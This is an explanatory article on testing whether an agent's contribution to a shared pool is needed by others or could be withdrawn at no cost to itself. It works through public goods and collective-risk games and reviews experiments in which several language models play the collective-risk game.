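# Testing whether AI agents' contributions are needed or could be withdrawn: a measure of cooperation

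## What it means to withdraw a contribution

A contribution is what an agent gives up or does for a resource or result that others share, such as money that a household pays into a common fund or computing time that one program spends on a task for a team of programs. Experimenters often measure cooperation among people, and more recently among AI agents, by counting contributions. The count doesn't distinguish between different kinds of contribution. An agent that puts 20 tokens into a common pool may be helping the others at its own expense, but it may also be getting back at least as much as it put in, or adding tokens to a pool that already has enough.

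One way to separate these cases is to ask what would have happened to the agent, and to everyone else, if the agent had held back. Withdrawing a contribution means removing it, or replacing it with a stated alternative, and recalculating what everyone gets. No established benchmark is called "withdrawal". This approach draws on game theory, where the rules often allow an exact answer, and on methods for estimating an agent's effect in systems too complicated to solve.

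In game theory, an agent's payoff is the number that the rules assign to it for an outcome, such as the tokens it holds at the end of a round. A public good is a resource that one agent can use without leaving less for the rest, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists national defence and clean air as examples. Free riding means benefiting from such a resource while leaving others to provide it. *Social Dilemmas* (1980) defines a social dilemma as a situation in which each individual gets a higher payoff by holding back, whatever the others do, but all are better off if all cooperate than if all hold back.

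A best response is the behaviour that gives an agent its highest payoff, given how the others behave. If every agent is playing a best response to the rest, none can gain by changing its behaviour alone, and the agents are in a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium can be bad for every agent, as it is in a social dilemma.

### Two effects and a direct cost

Write $u_i$ for the payoff of the agent in question and $u_j$ for the payoff of any other agent. Withdrawal has an effect on the agent itself,

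$$\Delta_{\text{own}} = u_i(\text{withdraw}) - u_i(\text{contribute}),$$

and an effect on the others together,

$$\Delta_{\text{others}} = \sum_{j \neq i} \left[ u_j(\text{withdraw}) - u_j(\text{contribute}) \right].$$

A contribution is *withdrawable* if $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ is zero or positive: the agent would have done at least as well without it. A contribution is *needed* if $\Delta_{\text{others}}$ is negative, meaning that the others would have been worse off without it. (The sum assumes that payoffs are comparable between agents, and it can hide one agent's gain behind another's loss, so with unequal players it is worth looking at the individual terms too.)

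Both effects differ from the direct cost of the act, which is what the agent hands over. *Coopshift* (2026), a paper on cooperation among language models, shows the difference in a game where each player can keep or contribute one unit. Suppose there are three players, each contributed unit returns 0.6 to every player, and only one player contributes. The contributor ends with 0.6 and the other two with 1.6 each. If the contributor had kept its unit, all three would have ended with 1. Its direct cost was 1, but its net private cost was only 0.4 because it got 0.6 back. Without its contribution, the other two would have had 1.2 less between them.

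The comparison changes one agent's action and holds everyone else's fixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same condition to its public goods game, in which contributing lowers the contributor's earnings "holding the partner's contribution fixed". If the partner would respond to withdrawal by giving less in the next round, the agent could lose more in the long run than it gains immediately.

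### Four combinations

As defined above, "needed" concerns the others' payoffs and "withdrawable" concerns the agent's own, so a contribution can be both, only one of the two, or neither. This differs from ordinary speech, in which a contribution the group needs is one that nobody can withdraw.

| | Withdrawable: the agent would do as well or better without the act | Not withdrawable: the agent would do worse without the act |
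|---|---|---|
| **Needed:** the others would do worse without it | Immediate self-interest does not explain the act | Self-interest is enough to explain the act |
| **Not needed:** the others would do as well or better without it | Waste, a hedge or habit | A private reward for the act |

A hypothetical case illustrates the bottom row. A group must raise 60 tokens for a project and already has them, but one agent adds 20 more, which bring the group no benefit. Withdrawing those 20 would harm nobody and would leave the agent 20 tokens richer. The agent may have made a mistake, it may give in every round regardless, or it may have paid before it could know the total, as insurance against a shortfall. If an outside sponsor paid every donor 25 tokens, the agent's 20 would still be useless to the group, but withdrawing them would leave the agent 5 tokens poorer.

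"Not withdrawable" is also a weaker property than "best response". Testing for it means comparing the contribution with one alternative, usually giving nothing, whereas a best response must do at least as well as every alternative. Suppose an agent gives 20 tokens when it would have earned more by giving 5 and less by giving 0. Its contribution is not a best response, but it is still not withdrawable as a whole.

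### The linear public goods game

Both effects have exact values in the linear public goods game. Each of $n$ players receives $y$ tokens and decides, at the same time as the others, how many of them, $g_i$, to put into a common pool. The rules multiply the pool by $m$ and divide the result equally, whoever paid in. Each token in the pool therefore returns $a = m/n$ tokens to every player. Economists call $a$ the marginal per-capita return; Croson and Marks (2000), in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, credit Isaac, Walker and Thomas with formalising it in 1984. A player's payoff is

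$$u_i = y - g_i + a \sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j .$$

Fehr and Gächter (1999) used this formula in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, with four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.6. The return is also 0.4 in CORE Econ's *Public goods game*, a classroom version, and in the main simulations in *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), a study of social norms among language-model agents.

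If all four players contribute their 20 tokens, the pool holds 80, the multiplier turns them into 128, and each player earns 32. If one player keeps its 20 tokens, the pool pays out only 96, or 24 each, so that player ends up with 44 and the other three with 24. The player who withdrew gains 12 tokens and the others lose 24 in total, so the contribution was both needed and withdrawable. The same reasoning applies to every player. The game's Nash equilibrium is for all of them to withdraw, which leaves each with 20 tokens, 12 fewer than under full contribution.

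For a player who withdraws $g$ tokens, the general expressions are

$$\Delta_{\text{own}} = g(1 - a), \qquad \Delta_{\text{others}} = -(n-1)\,a\,g .$$

Neither depends on what the others contribute. Whenever $a$ is below 1, a contribution is *dominated*, meaning that it lowers the agent's own payoff whatever the others do. As a result, when Hintze and Adami (2024) added always-contributing AI agents to a simulated evolving population in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, the multiplier at which the remaining players began to contribute did not change.

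Adding the two effects gives the change for the whole group, $g(1 - m)$. The group loses from a withdrawal only if the multiplier is above 1, and the agent gains from it only if the multiplier is below the number of players. Between those limits, the game is a social dilemma. Below a multiplier of 1, a contribution can count as needed even though it makes the group worse off. One of the settings in *Learning in public goods games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2025) has two players with 4 coins each and a multiplier of 0.5. A player who contributes all 4 coins loses 3, and the other player gains 1. The contribution counts as needed because the other player would lose that coin without it, but it leaves the group with 2 fewer coins.

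### When the contribution pays for itself

If the multiplier rises to 6 and everything else in the four-player game stays the same, each token returns 1.5 to its owner. Full contribution then pays everyone 120, and a player who withdraws gets 110, which is 10 tokens less. Contributing 20 tokens has the same direct cost as before, but it no longer shows any willingness to bear a cost, because a player with no interest in the others would also contribute.

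A large multiplier alone does not produce this result. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) has language models play with a multiplier of 5, but each token contributed returns only 0.5 to each player, which implies ten players. In the comparison below, every player contributes 20 tokens, and then one withdraws.

| Players and multiplier | Return per token | Each earns if all contribute | The one who withdraws earns | Each of the others then earns | Own effect | Effect on the others |
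|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 players, 1.6 | 0.4 | 32 | 44 | 24 | +12 | −24 |
| 4 players, 6 | 1.5 | 120 | 110 | 90 | −10 | −90 |
| 10 players, 5 | 0.5 | 100 | 110 | 90 | +10 | −90 |

The two games with the high multipliers both end with 110 tokens for the player who held back and 90 for each of the others. In the four-player game, that player would have earned 10 tokens more by contributing, even though it looks like a successful free rider in both games when compared with the others. The right comparison is between the agent's payoff and what the same agent would have earned by contributing. When the multiplier equals the number of players, the agent earns the same either way, and contributing still helps the others.

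Orzan and colleagues tested whether learning agents follow this boundary. They trained pairs of reinforcement-learning agents, which adjust their behaviour by trial and error to increase a reward, on four multipliers at once. The reward was the game's rescaled payoff. When the agents could see the multiplier and could not communicate, they learned to contribute at 2.5 and 3.5 and to keep their coins at 0.5 and 1.5. The same trained agent would look cooperative in one game and selfish in the next, although its objective had not changed. This result is partly due to the design, since the experimenters chose multipliers at which agents with full information settle on the dominant choice. It is still a good calibration case because the reward is known and the withdrawal calculation predicts the behaviour.

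Reuben and Riedl (2008), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, combined both kinds of incentive in one group. Two of the three members received 0.5 from each token in the pool, and the third received 1.5. When members could not punish each other, the high-return members gave 17.03 of their 20 tokens on average and the low-return members gave 4.50. Measured by gift size, the high-return members were almost four times as generous, but they profited by half a token on each token they gave, which brought the other two members a total of 1. Low-return members lost half a token on each token they gave, which brought the other two a total of 2. Reuben and Riedl note that it is unclear whether the high-return members' giving should count as kind or as merely selfish.

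Comparisons between language models can go wrong in a similar way. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents choose in each round between two institutions, one of which allowed members to reward and punish each other. Each institution multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and divided the result among those members only, so the return on a token depended on how many had joined: about 0.23 with all seven inside, 0.8 with two. GPT-4o-mini gave slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, 14.88 tokens against 14.34. But the DeepSeek agents chose the sanctioning institution 98 per cent of the time and the GPT-4o-mini agents 59 per cent. If that second figure reflects groups that typically split four to three, the net private cost was roughly 8 tokens a round for GPT-4o-mini and 11 for DeepSeek-V3, and the order reverses. (This leaves out the rewards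 and punishments, which change the incentives again.)

### Giving at a loss

People often make contributions that are needed and could be withdrawn. *Aging and wisdom*, a review, cites a meta-analysis by Zelmer of 27 studies in which the average contribution was 37.7 per cent of the endowment, where immediate self-interest predicts zero. The payoffs rule out only immediate self-interest and leave several other explanations possible, so the whole amount can't be assumed to reflect concern for others.

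How much people give depends on the return. In *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions*, van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues (2020) tested twelve returns between 0.367 and 0.833 on 648 participants, who played in groups of three with new partners every round. Contributions rose steeply up to a return of about 0.55 and had almost stopped rising by 0.7, at around 63 per cent of the maximum. In a group of fixed size, however, a higher return makes giving both cheaper for the giver and more useful to everyone else. Enlarging the group at a constant return would separate these effects, since the others' total benefit would grow while the giver's cost stayed the same. Van den Berg and colleagues report that earlier studies of group size found mixed and mostly weak effects, at least in groups that were not very large. This is some evidence that people respond more to the cost of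 giving than to the total good it does, although the benefit to each person also stays the same in such studies.

Some contributions may be mistakes. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) points out that contributions often decline over the rounds of an experiment, and that this could happen either because altruists become disappointed or because confused players gradually learn which choice earns them the most. *Resistance to extreme strategies, rather than prosocial preferences, can explain human cooperation* (Kümmerli, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2010) suggests another explanation. In the usual game the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, so a player who merely avoids extremes will appear generous. The same habit should make players whose selfish choice is to contribute the maximum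 give less than that. Reuben and Riedl's high-return members did fall short of the maximum, by about 3 tokens out of 20. But their contributions also followed what the low-return members had given in the previous round, which a dislike of extremes would not predict.

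## Calculating who is needed when a target must be met

In the linear game, each token helps the others by the same amount however much they have already given. Many shared projects instead require a group to raise a fixed sum or go without, and anything beyond that sum adds nothing. Economists call what such a project provides a threshold or discrete public good. Whether the others need a particular contribution then depends on what everyone else has given, and a tester who knows the target can calculate it exactly.

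If the pool $X$ exceeds the target $T$ by $s = X - T$, any one agent can withdraw up to $s$ without changing the outcome. An agent's contribution $x_i$ is *redundant* if it is no larger than $s$, because the group would still meet the target if that contribution alone were removed. A contribution larger than $s$ is *pivotal*, because the group would miss the target without it. With a target of 120 and a pool of 130, a player who contributed 20 could take back 10 without affecting anyone else, but if the player took back 11, the group would lose the whole project.

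The surplus can be withdrawn only once. If two players each took back 10, the pool would drop to 110 and the project would fail, though either withdrawal alone would have been harmless. Dividing credit among contributors who can replace one another therefore takes a different calculation. Many players can also be pivotal at once. If six players pay 20 each toward a target of 120, the surplus is zero and the project depends on all of them.

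### Choosing exactly who pays

Groups sometimes arrange this on purpose. *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems* (van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, 1983) reports small-group experiments in which each person could contribute a fixed amount of money toward a public good, which was also money. The group received the good only if at least a specified number of people contributed. Only some groups could talk beforehand.

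The groups that talked worked out how many contributors they needed and named them, forming what is called a minimal contributing set. Every group that designated such a set obtained the good, with very little waste. The groups that could not talk fell short 35 per cent of the time, and slightly over half of the successful ones had more contributors than necessary, so only about three in ten of the silent groups got the number exactly right.

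Van de Kragt and colleagues suggest that the arrangement works because each member of the set is critical to obtaining the good and knows it. A member who withdrew would keep the contribution but lose the good. Contributing is still not always the best choice, since a member who pays while another defaults wastes the money. But each member can expect the others to reason the same way.

This makes it harder to infer an agent's motives from what it gives. If the good is worth more to a member than the contribution costs, a pivotal contribution is needed but not withdrawable, so self-interest is enough to explain it. The better a group coordinates, the less a tester can learn from its payments about whether anyone would bear a cost for others. Counting contributions would also penalise people outside the set, who kept their money because another payment would have achieved nothing.

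### When the target is uncertain

Often nobody knows how much will be enough. McBride (2010), in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, analyses a game in which each player either contributes one unit at cost $c$ or keeps it, and every player receives a benefit $v$ if enough of them contribute. Nobody gets a refund. From one player's point of view there are three possibilities. The project may be a lost cause, which fails even with the player's unit; the unit may be pivotal; or it may be redundant. The player pays $c$ in all three cases, but the unit changes the outcome only when it is pivotal. Contributing therefore raises the player's expected payoff when

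$$\Pr(\text{pivotal}) \times v > c .$$

For example, a group of five might face a target that is equally likely to be one, two, three, four or five contributors, with each contribution costing 1 token. If the other four contribute, the fifth player's token matters only when the target is five, which has a probability of 0.2. If the good is worth 6 tokens to each player, the fifth player can expect a return of 1.2 tokens from contributing 1, so a purely selfish player would contribute. If the good is worth 3, the expected return is 0.6 and the same player would keep the token. On average, the player would then gain 0.4 tokens by withdrawing the contribution and the other four would lose 2.4 in total, so this contribution is both needed and withdrawable.

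In both versions the token is redundant four times out of five. With the good worth 6, contributing it was still the selfish best response when the player made the choice, though a tester who looked only at the final count would call it a waste. The tester has to judge an agent's choice by the probabilities the agent faced at the time, and use the final outcome only to judge what the contribution achieved.

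More uncertainty about the target can raise or lower contributions, because it spreads the chance of being pivotal over more possible totals. *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (McBride, 2004) proves for a large class of cases that a wider spread increases equilibrium contributions when the good is valuable enough relative to the cost of contributing, and can reduce them when it is not. In the example above, if everyone knew the target was three, there would be an equilibrium with three contributors whether the good was worth 6 or 3. When the target may be anything from one to five, the prediction is five contributors if the good is worth 6 and none if it is worth 3.

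McBride tested these predictions with students in groups of five, which a computer reshuffled every round. Before choosing, each student estimated how likely it was that none, one, two, three or four of the others would contribute, and earned more for accurate estimates. The results only weakly supported the predictions. Contributions often moved in the expected direction, but not in every condition, and the students did not follow the payoff-maximising rule exactly. But they were more likely to contribute when their stated beliefs implied a higher chance that their contribution would be pivotal.

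### The collective-risk game

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to language models in the most detail. It uses the collective-risk game, which researchers introduced to study cooperation on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone then sees what each player paid. The target is 120 units, which is 20 per player or 2 per player per round. If the pool reaches the target, all players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a single lottery for the whole group wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability $p$. Players never get back what they paid into the pool.

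Suppose all six players have paid 20, so that the pool holds exactly 120, and one of them withdraws the full 20. The group now misses the target. The player who withdrew holds 40 units and keeps them with probability $1-p$, while each of the other five holds 20 and keeps them with the same probability. The two effects are

$$\Delta_{\text{own}} = 40(1-p) - 20 = 20 - 40p, \qquad \Delta_{\text{others}} = -5 \times 20p = -100p .$$

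| Before the withdrawal | Own expected payoff | Each other player's expected payoff | Own effect | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool exactly 120, $p = 0.9$ | 20 → 4 | 20 → 2 | −16 | −90 |
| Pool exactly 120, $p = 0.5$ | 20 → 20 | 20 → 10 | 0 | −50 |
| Pool exactly 120, $p = 0.1$ | 20 → 36 | 20 → 18 | +16 | −10 |
| Pool exactly 120, $p = 0$ | 20 → 40 | 20 → 20 | +20 | 0 |
| The others have already paid 120, any $p$ | 20 → 40 | 16 → 16 | +20 | 0 |

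The player pays the same 20 units in every row. At a risk of 0.9, the payment protects the player's own savings as well as everyone else's, so a selfish player would make it too. At 0.1, withdrawing would leave the player much better off and the others slightly worse off, so immediate self-interest cannot explain the payment. At zero risk, there is no disaster to prevent. In the last row, the other five have already filled the pool by paying 24 each, so the player's 20 units are wasted even at a risk of 0.9.

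As in the linear game with a multiplier below 1, the others can need a contribution that leaves the group worse off. At $p = 0.1$, a player who withdraws gains 16 and the rest lose 10, so the group's total rises. At $p = 0.3$, the player gains 8 and the rest lose 30, so the total falls. Yet at 0.3 the group would have done better if nobody had paid, because each player would then expect 28 units, against 20 if everyone pays a fair share. One player's withdrawal is harmful here because the other five have already spent their money. Huynh and colleagues show that, measured by total expected payoff, reaching the target is worthwhile only when $p$ is above one half, and that below this the best plan is for nobody to pay.

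The answer also depends on how much the player withdraws. At $p = 0.1$, a player who takes back only 2 of the 20 units has 22 and a one-in-ten chance of losing them, which averages 19.8, slightly less than the certain 20. Taking back all 20 averages 36. The contribution as a whole is therefore withdrawable, although the last 2 units by themselves are not.

Huynh and colleagues prove that, if players do not randomise and $p$ is below 1, the game has only two kinds of equilibrium outcome. Either nobody pays, or the pool ends at exactly 120 and no player pays more than $40p$. A pool with a surplus can't be an equilibrium, since some player could pay 2 less and the target would still be met. The second kind exists only when $p$ is at least one half, whereas paying nothing is an equilibrium at every level of risk. An agent that holds back at high risk may therefore be making a best response to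 a group it expects to fail.

### Five models in the game

Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five companies: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. They chose models that a company might plausibly deploy as many agents at once. The versions of Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 they used had no reasoning mode. In every round, each player received a fresh prompt with the rules and the full history of payments. The standard prompt called the pool a "climate account" and stated that the group must reach the target. It included two hints at an equal split but did not specify what the player should aim for.

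The study covers 3,950 games. In self-play, six copies of one model played together at eleven levels of risk from 0 to 1, and the experimenters repeated some of these levels with altered prompts. In the scripted games, one model played with five partners that followed a fixed rule. In the mixed groups, two models filled the six places in every possible split. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that having ten games per condition limits statistical power, and they restrict their claims to these five models in this one game. Ten games are enough to distinguish a model that contributes 20 units from one that contributes nothing, but smaller differences are less certain. For instance, Grok 4.20 contributed about 6 units more at high risk than at low risk in the main self-play games, but only about 2 more when the experimenters reran the same prompt.

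The table shows the average payment per player in self-play, out of 40 units. The last three columns come from a version of the prompt that stated a selfish goal.

| Model | $p=0$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.9$ | Selfish goal, $p=0$ | Selfish goal, $p=0.1$ | Selfish goal, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
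| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the standard prompt, four of the models paid roughly a fair share at every positive level of risk. By contrast, human groups playing under the same rules in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 0.9 and in none at 0.1.

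A model could show a flat pattern above zero risk without ignoring the stakes. A cautious player might prefer a certain 20 units to a gamble worth 36 on average. Huynh and colleagues calculate that at $p = 0.1$ this preference would require a coefficient of relative risk aversion (a standard measure of how strongly someone dislikes gambles) of at least 0.85. A player might also pay out of concern for the other five, who lose something if one player withdraws. To rule out both explanations, a tester needs situations in which paying protects nobody.

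### Paying when there is no risk

Zero risk is one such situation, because every player keeps its remaining money whether or not the pool reaches 120. A payment only makes the payer poorer, so it is a dominated contribution. Unlike a dominated contribution in the linear game, it doesn't change the other five players' payoffs, so even an agent that cared only about those payoffs would have no reason to make it. The payment can't be an investment in later cooperation either, since the others' future payments would be worth nothing to the agent.

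At zero risk, every player controlled by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 still contributed, while GPT-5.6 Luna's players never did. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite wasted exactly half of its money in every game. A scorer who counted contributions or targets reached would have recorded perfect cooperation.

The prompt told the models that the group must reach the target, but this may not explain why they paid at zero risk. When Huynh and colleagues tried a neutral version without "must", the word "disaster" or the reference to the climate, the same four models still paid between 18 and 40 units on average. The experimenters also deleted the hints at an equal split, though only at positive risk, and no model paid significantly less. Qwen3-235B's average rose from about 18 units to 35. Its groups went from never reaching the target to always reaching it, while each player's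 expected payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2.

Stating a goal had a much larger effect. The experimenters kept the neutral wording but added an opening paragraph telling each player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution fell from 18.0 units under the neutral wording to 0.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.9 to 1.4, and Qwen3-235B's from 18.1 to 4.8. Grok 4.20's barely changed. The first two models were evidently able to withhold a useless payment, which is evidence against inability as the cause of their earlier behaviour. With no stated goal, they may have assumed that their task was to reach the target. It is unclear whether the new instruction had this effect because it was selfish or merely because it was clear, since Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording and did not try telling players to maximise the group's payoff.

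Even with the selfish goal, most of the models did not calculate carefully at positive risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still paid a fair share at $p = 0.1$, where a risk-neutral selfish player would withdraw. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. Qwen3-235B paid less at every risk level and never reached the target, even at $p = 0.9$, where its players had the most to lose.

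In each of 150 games, Huynh and colleagues also asked one player to compare two plans: paying 2 every round and reaching the target, or paying nothing and missing it. They asked in separate calls that did not affect play. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the plan with the higher average payoff every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84 per cent. The models' answers changed with the risk, but the same players' payments hardly did, averaging 20.1 units at low risk and 20.3 at high risk. The question gives the outcome of each plan, so a correct answer does not show that the model had predicted what its partners would do. Huynh and colleagues did not ask the question at zero risk.

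### Paying after the outcome is settled

The second clean test uses cases where the outcome is settled, meaning that no further contribution can change whether the group meets the target. The outcome is settled once the pool has reached 120, or once it is so low that the group would miss the target even if all six players paid the maximum in every remaining round. From then on, a payment can't change anyone else's expected payoff. It lowers the payer's own, unless the target is out of reach and disaster is certain, in which case the payer would lose the money anyway.

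Huynh and colleagues used scripted partners to fix the outcome in advance. If five partners always pay 0, the target is unreachable because the sixth player has only 40 units. If they always pay 4, they add 20 units a round and fill the pool by the end of round six. A selfish player who knew the script would pay nothing in either case, but the models paid something in all 500 of these games. The models weren't told about the script, so they might have paid in the first rounds to encourage their partners or as insurance. By round six or seven, the payments already made determine the outcome, so no belief about the partners can justify another payment. The table shows the average units paid per game before and after that point.

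| Model | After it, partners always pay 0 | After it, partners always pay 4 | Before it, partners always pay 0 | Before it, partners always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.2 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 8.1 | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 11.1 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 16.7 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed a full share in the zero-risk test, but they almost always stopped contributing once the outcome was settled. This fits a rule of contributing until the group has reached the target or has no chance of doing so, whatever the target is worth. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 failed both tests. Qwen3-235B even gave more with partners who gave nothing (29.9 units in total) than with partners who gave their fair share (18.1). This looks like an attempt to make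 up for the others, but the gap was far too large for one player to fill.

Some of the late payments may be arithmetic mistakes. The prompt listed every past payment but not the running total, so a model had to add up the pool itself, which Huynh and colleagues name as a limitation. The sum was possible from the information given. In self-play, Claude Haiku 4.5's players paid nothing in round ten 89 per cent of the time when the pool already held 120, and only 12 per cent when it did not. This doesn't show that Qwen3-235B or Grok 4.20 could do it too, so a test that displayed the total would be a better guide to their motives.

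In self-play, Grok 4.20's groups reached the target between the sixth and seventh rounds on average, and each player then paid in another 13 units that the group didn't need. Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both met the target in every game, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's players had an expected payoff of 20 units, averaged over all levels of risk, compared with 5 for Grok 4.20's. Part of the overpayment depended on the wording of the prompt, since one rephrasing with identical rules lowered Grok 4.20's average contribution from 35.1 units to 20.6.

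### The last payment

Qwen3-235B had the opposite problem at the end of the game. In self-play, its players paid 2 units in nearly every decision for nine rounds, and then 95 per cent of them paid nothing in the tenth. The pool typically stood at 108 before the final round, so six more payments of 2 would have met the target. Only 2 of the 110 groups reached it, but all 110 would have if every player had repeated its ninth-round payment.

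The harm from skipping a payment is clearest in the scripted games. When playing with five partners who always pay 2 units, Qwen3-235B skipped its last payment in 47 of 50 games. The group then missed the target by exactly 2 units, so the skipped payment was pivotal. At a risk of 0.9, keeping those 2 units cut the model's expected payoff from 20 units to 2.2 and each partner's from 20 to 2. Even at a risk of 0.1, the model's expected payoff fell slightly, from 20 to 19.8. This was not free riding, because the model harmed itself as well as its partners.

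Six copies of Qwen3-235B are a harder case for the withdrawal test. When the pool stands at 108 and the other five players pay nothing, one player's 2 units would raise it only to 110, which is still short of the target. Given what the others do, no single skipped payment makes a difference, but together the skipped payments cause the group to fail. A tester who changes one player's action at a time would find nobody responsible, and has to restore all the missing payments at once to find the cause.

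Huynh and colleagues sorted the final decisions in all games with the standard prompt by the amount in the pool after round nine. If the pool held exactly 108, each player's 2 units were pivotal if the others also paid 2. If it held between 110 and 118, the other five could reach the target without the sixth. The table gives the percentage of players who paid nothing in round ten.

| Model | Target already reached | Others' fair shares would be enough | Own 2 units pivotal |
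|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 94 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80 | 93 | 93 |
| Grok 4.20 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Qwen3-235B skipped equally often whether or not the group needed its payment. It hardly ever stopped paying in rounds seven to nine when the pool was already full, so its behaviour depended on the round number, not the state of the pool. GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to paying only when its contribution mattered. This caused problems when six copies played together, because all six could see a surplus large enough for one player to skip. Its groups reached the target in 92 per cent of the 99 games that were exactly on pace after nine rounds, but in only 27 per cent of the 26 games that were ahead of pace.

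### Groups of two models

When contributions would add up to exactly the target, the group misses it if one partner fails to pay. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite met the target every time, but when Qwen3-235B took one of the six places, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Across all the mixed groups, 323 that included Qwen3-235B missed the target. Huynh and colleagues replaced Qwen3-235B's final-round zeros with payments of 2 and left every other recorded action unchanged. With that change, 298 of the 323 would have succeeded. This reverses the withdrawal calculation by adding a missing contribution instead of removing one. The researchers describe it as arithmetic on recorded games, not a test of what would happen if the model changed.

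A model's payments can be redundant in a group of its own copies but necessary in a group with other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to pay slightly more than its fair share, and five copies of it playing with one Qwen3-235B player met the target in all 30 games. Adding one Grok 4.20 player to five copies of Qwen3-235B was usually enough for the group to reach the target, which it did in 25 of 30 games. At a risk of 0.9, the five Qwen3-235B players had an expected payoff of 13.5 units each in these groups, compared with 2.2 in groups of only Qwen3-235B. The Grok 4.20 player received 8.8. The others clearly benefited from its presence, but Grok 4.20 pays heavily in every kind of group, which is a reason not to conclude that it noticed their need.

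Within a group, a player who pays less has a higher expected payoff than one who pays more, unless the target is missed and disaster is certain, because all six players face the same pool and the same lottery. Huynh and colleagues used the recorded payoffs to simulate populations in which agents tend to copy models that earn more than their own. When the whole population was a single group of six, this process favoured Qwen3-235B. At a risk of 0.9, the models it selected reached the target in 47 per cent of self-play games, compared with 76 per cent for a model picked at random. In a population of 30, with groups drawn at random, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took over at risks of 0.5 and 0.9. Rewarding agents for doing better than their immediate partners can therefore select the agent whose missing payment causes the failure. The outcome also depends on which models are included. When Qwen3-235B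 was left out, GPT-5.6 Luna won in the single group.

Three of the models paid less as the number of Grok 4.20 players in their group increased. In groups with five Grok 4.20 players, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 16.1 units, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 14.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna 10.5. Little of the shortfall for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could be free riding, because about nine tenths of it came after the pool was full, when further payments would have helped nobody. Most of GPT-5.6 Luna's shortfall came earlier, while the group still needed money. GPT-5.6 Luna also paid less when Grok 4.20 had opened with larger payments, but the experimenters did not assign those openings at random, so they may not be the cause. If GPT-5.6 Luna was adjusting to its partners, it would probably have paid more had they paid less, and a calculation that holds its payments fixed would overstate how much the group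 needed Grok 4.20.

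## When others respond to withdrawal: repetition, punishment and contracts

The calculations so far kept everyone else's actions fixed. Real partners may respond to a withdrawal by paying less in later rounds, fining the agent that held back, or holding it to a contract. A contribution that is withdrawable in one round may therefore not be withdrawable over a whole relationship.

### When one withdrawal ends cooperation

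In the four-player linear game, each player earns 32 tokens if all contribute, a lone player who withdraws earns 44, and everyone earns 20 if nobody contributes. Suppose the same four players meet again and again, and all of them contribute until someone withdraws, after which nobody ever contributes again. Game theorists call this a grim trigger strategy. Let $\delta$ be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with the current one, for example because the game continues after each round with probability $\delta$. A player who keeps contributing can expect

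$$32 + 32\delta + 32\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{32}{1-\delta},$$

while a player who withdraws now gets 44 once and 20 in every later round:

$$44 + \frac{20\,\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ shows that contributing is at least as good when

$$32 \geq 44(1-\delta) + 20\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \geq 0.5 .$$

Withdrawing gains 12 tokens immediately and loses 12 in each later round. At a weight of 0.5, the later rounds together count as much as the current one, so the gain and the loss cancel out. The threat is also credible, because once the others have stopped, a player who contributes 20 tokens gets only 8 back and has no reason to resume alone.

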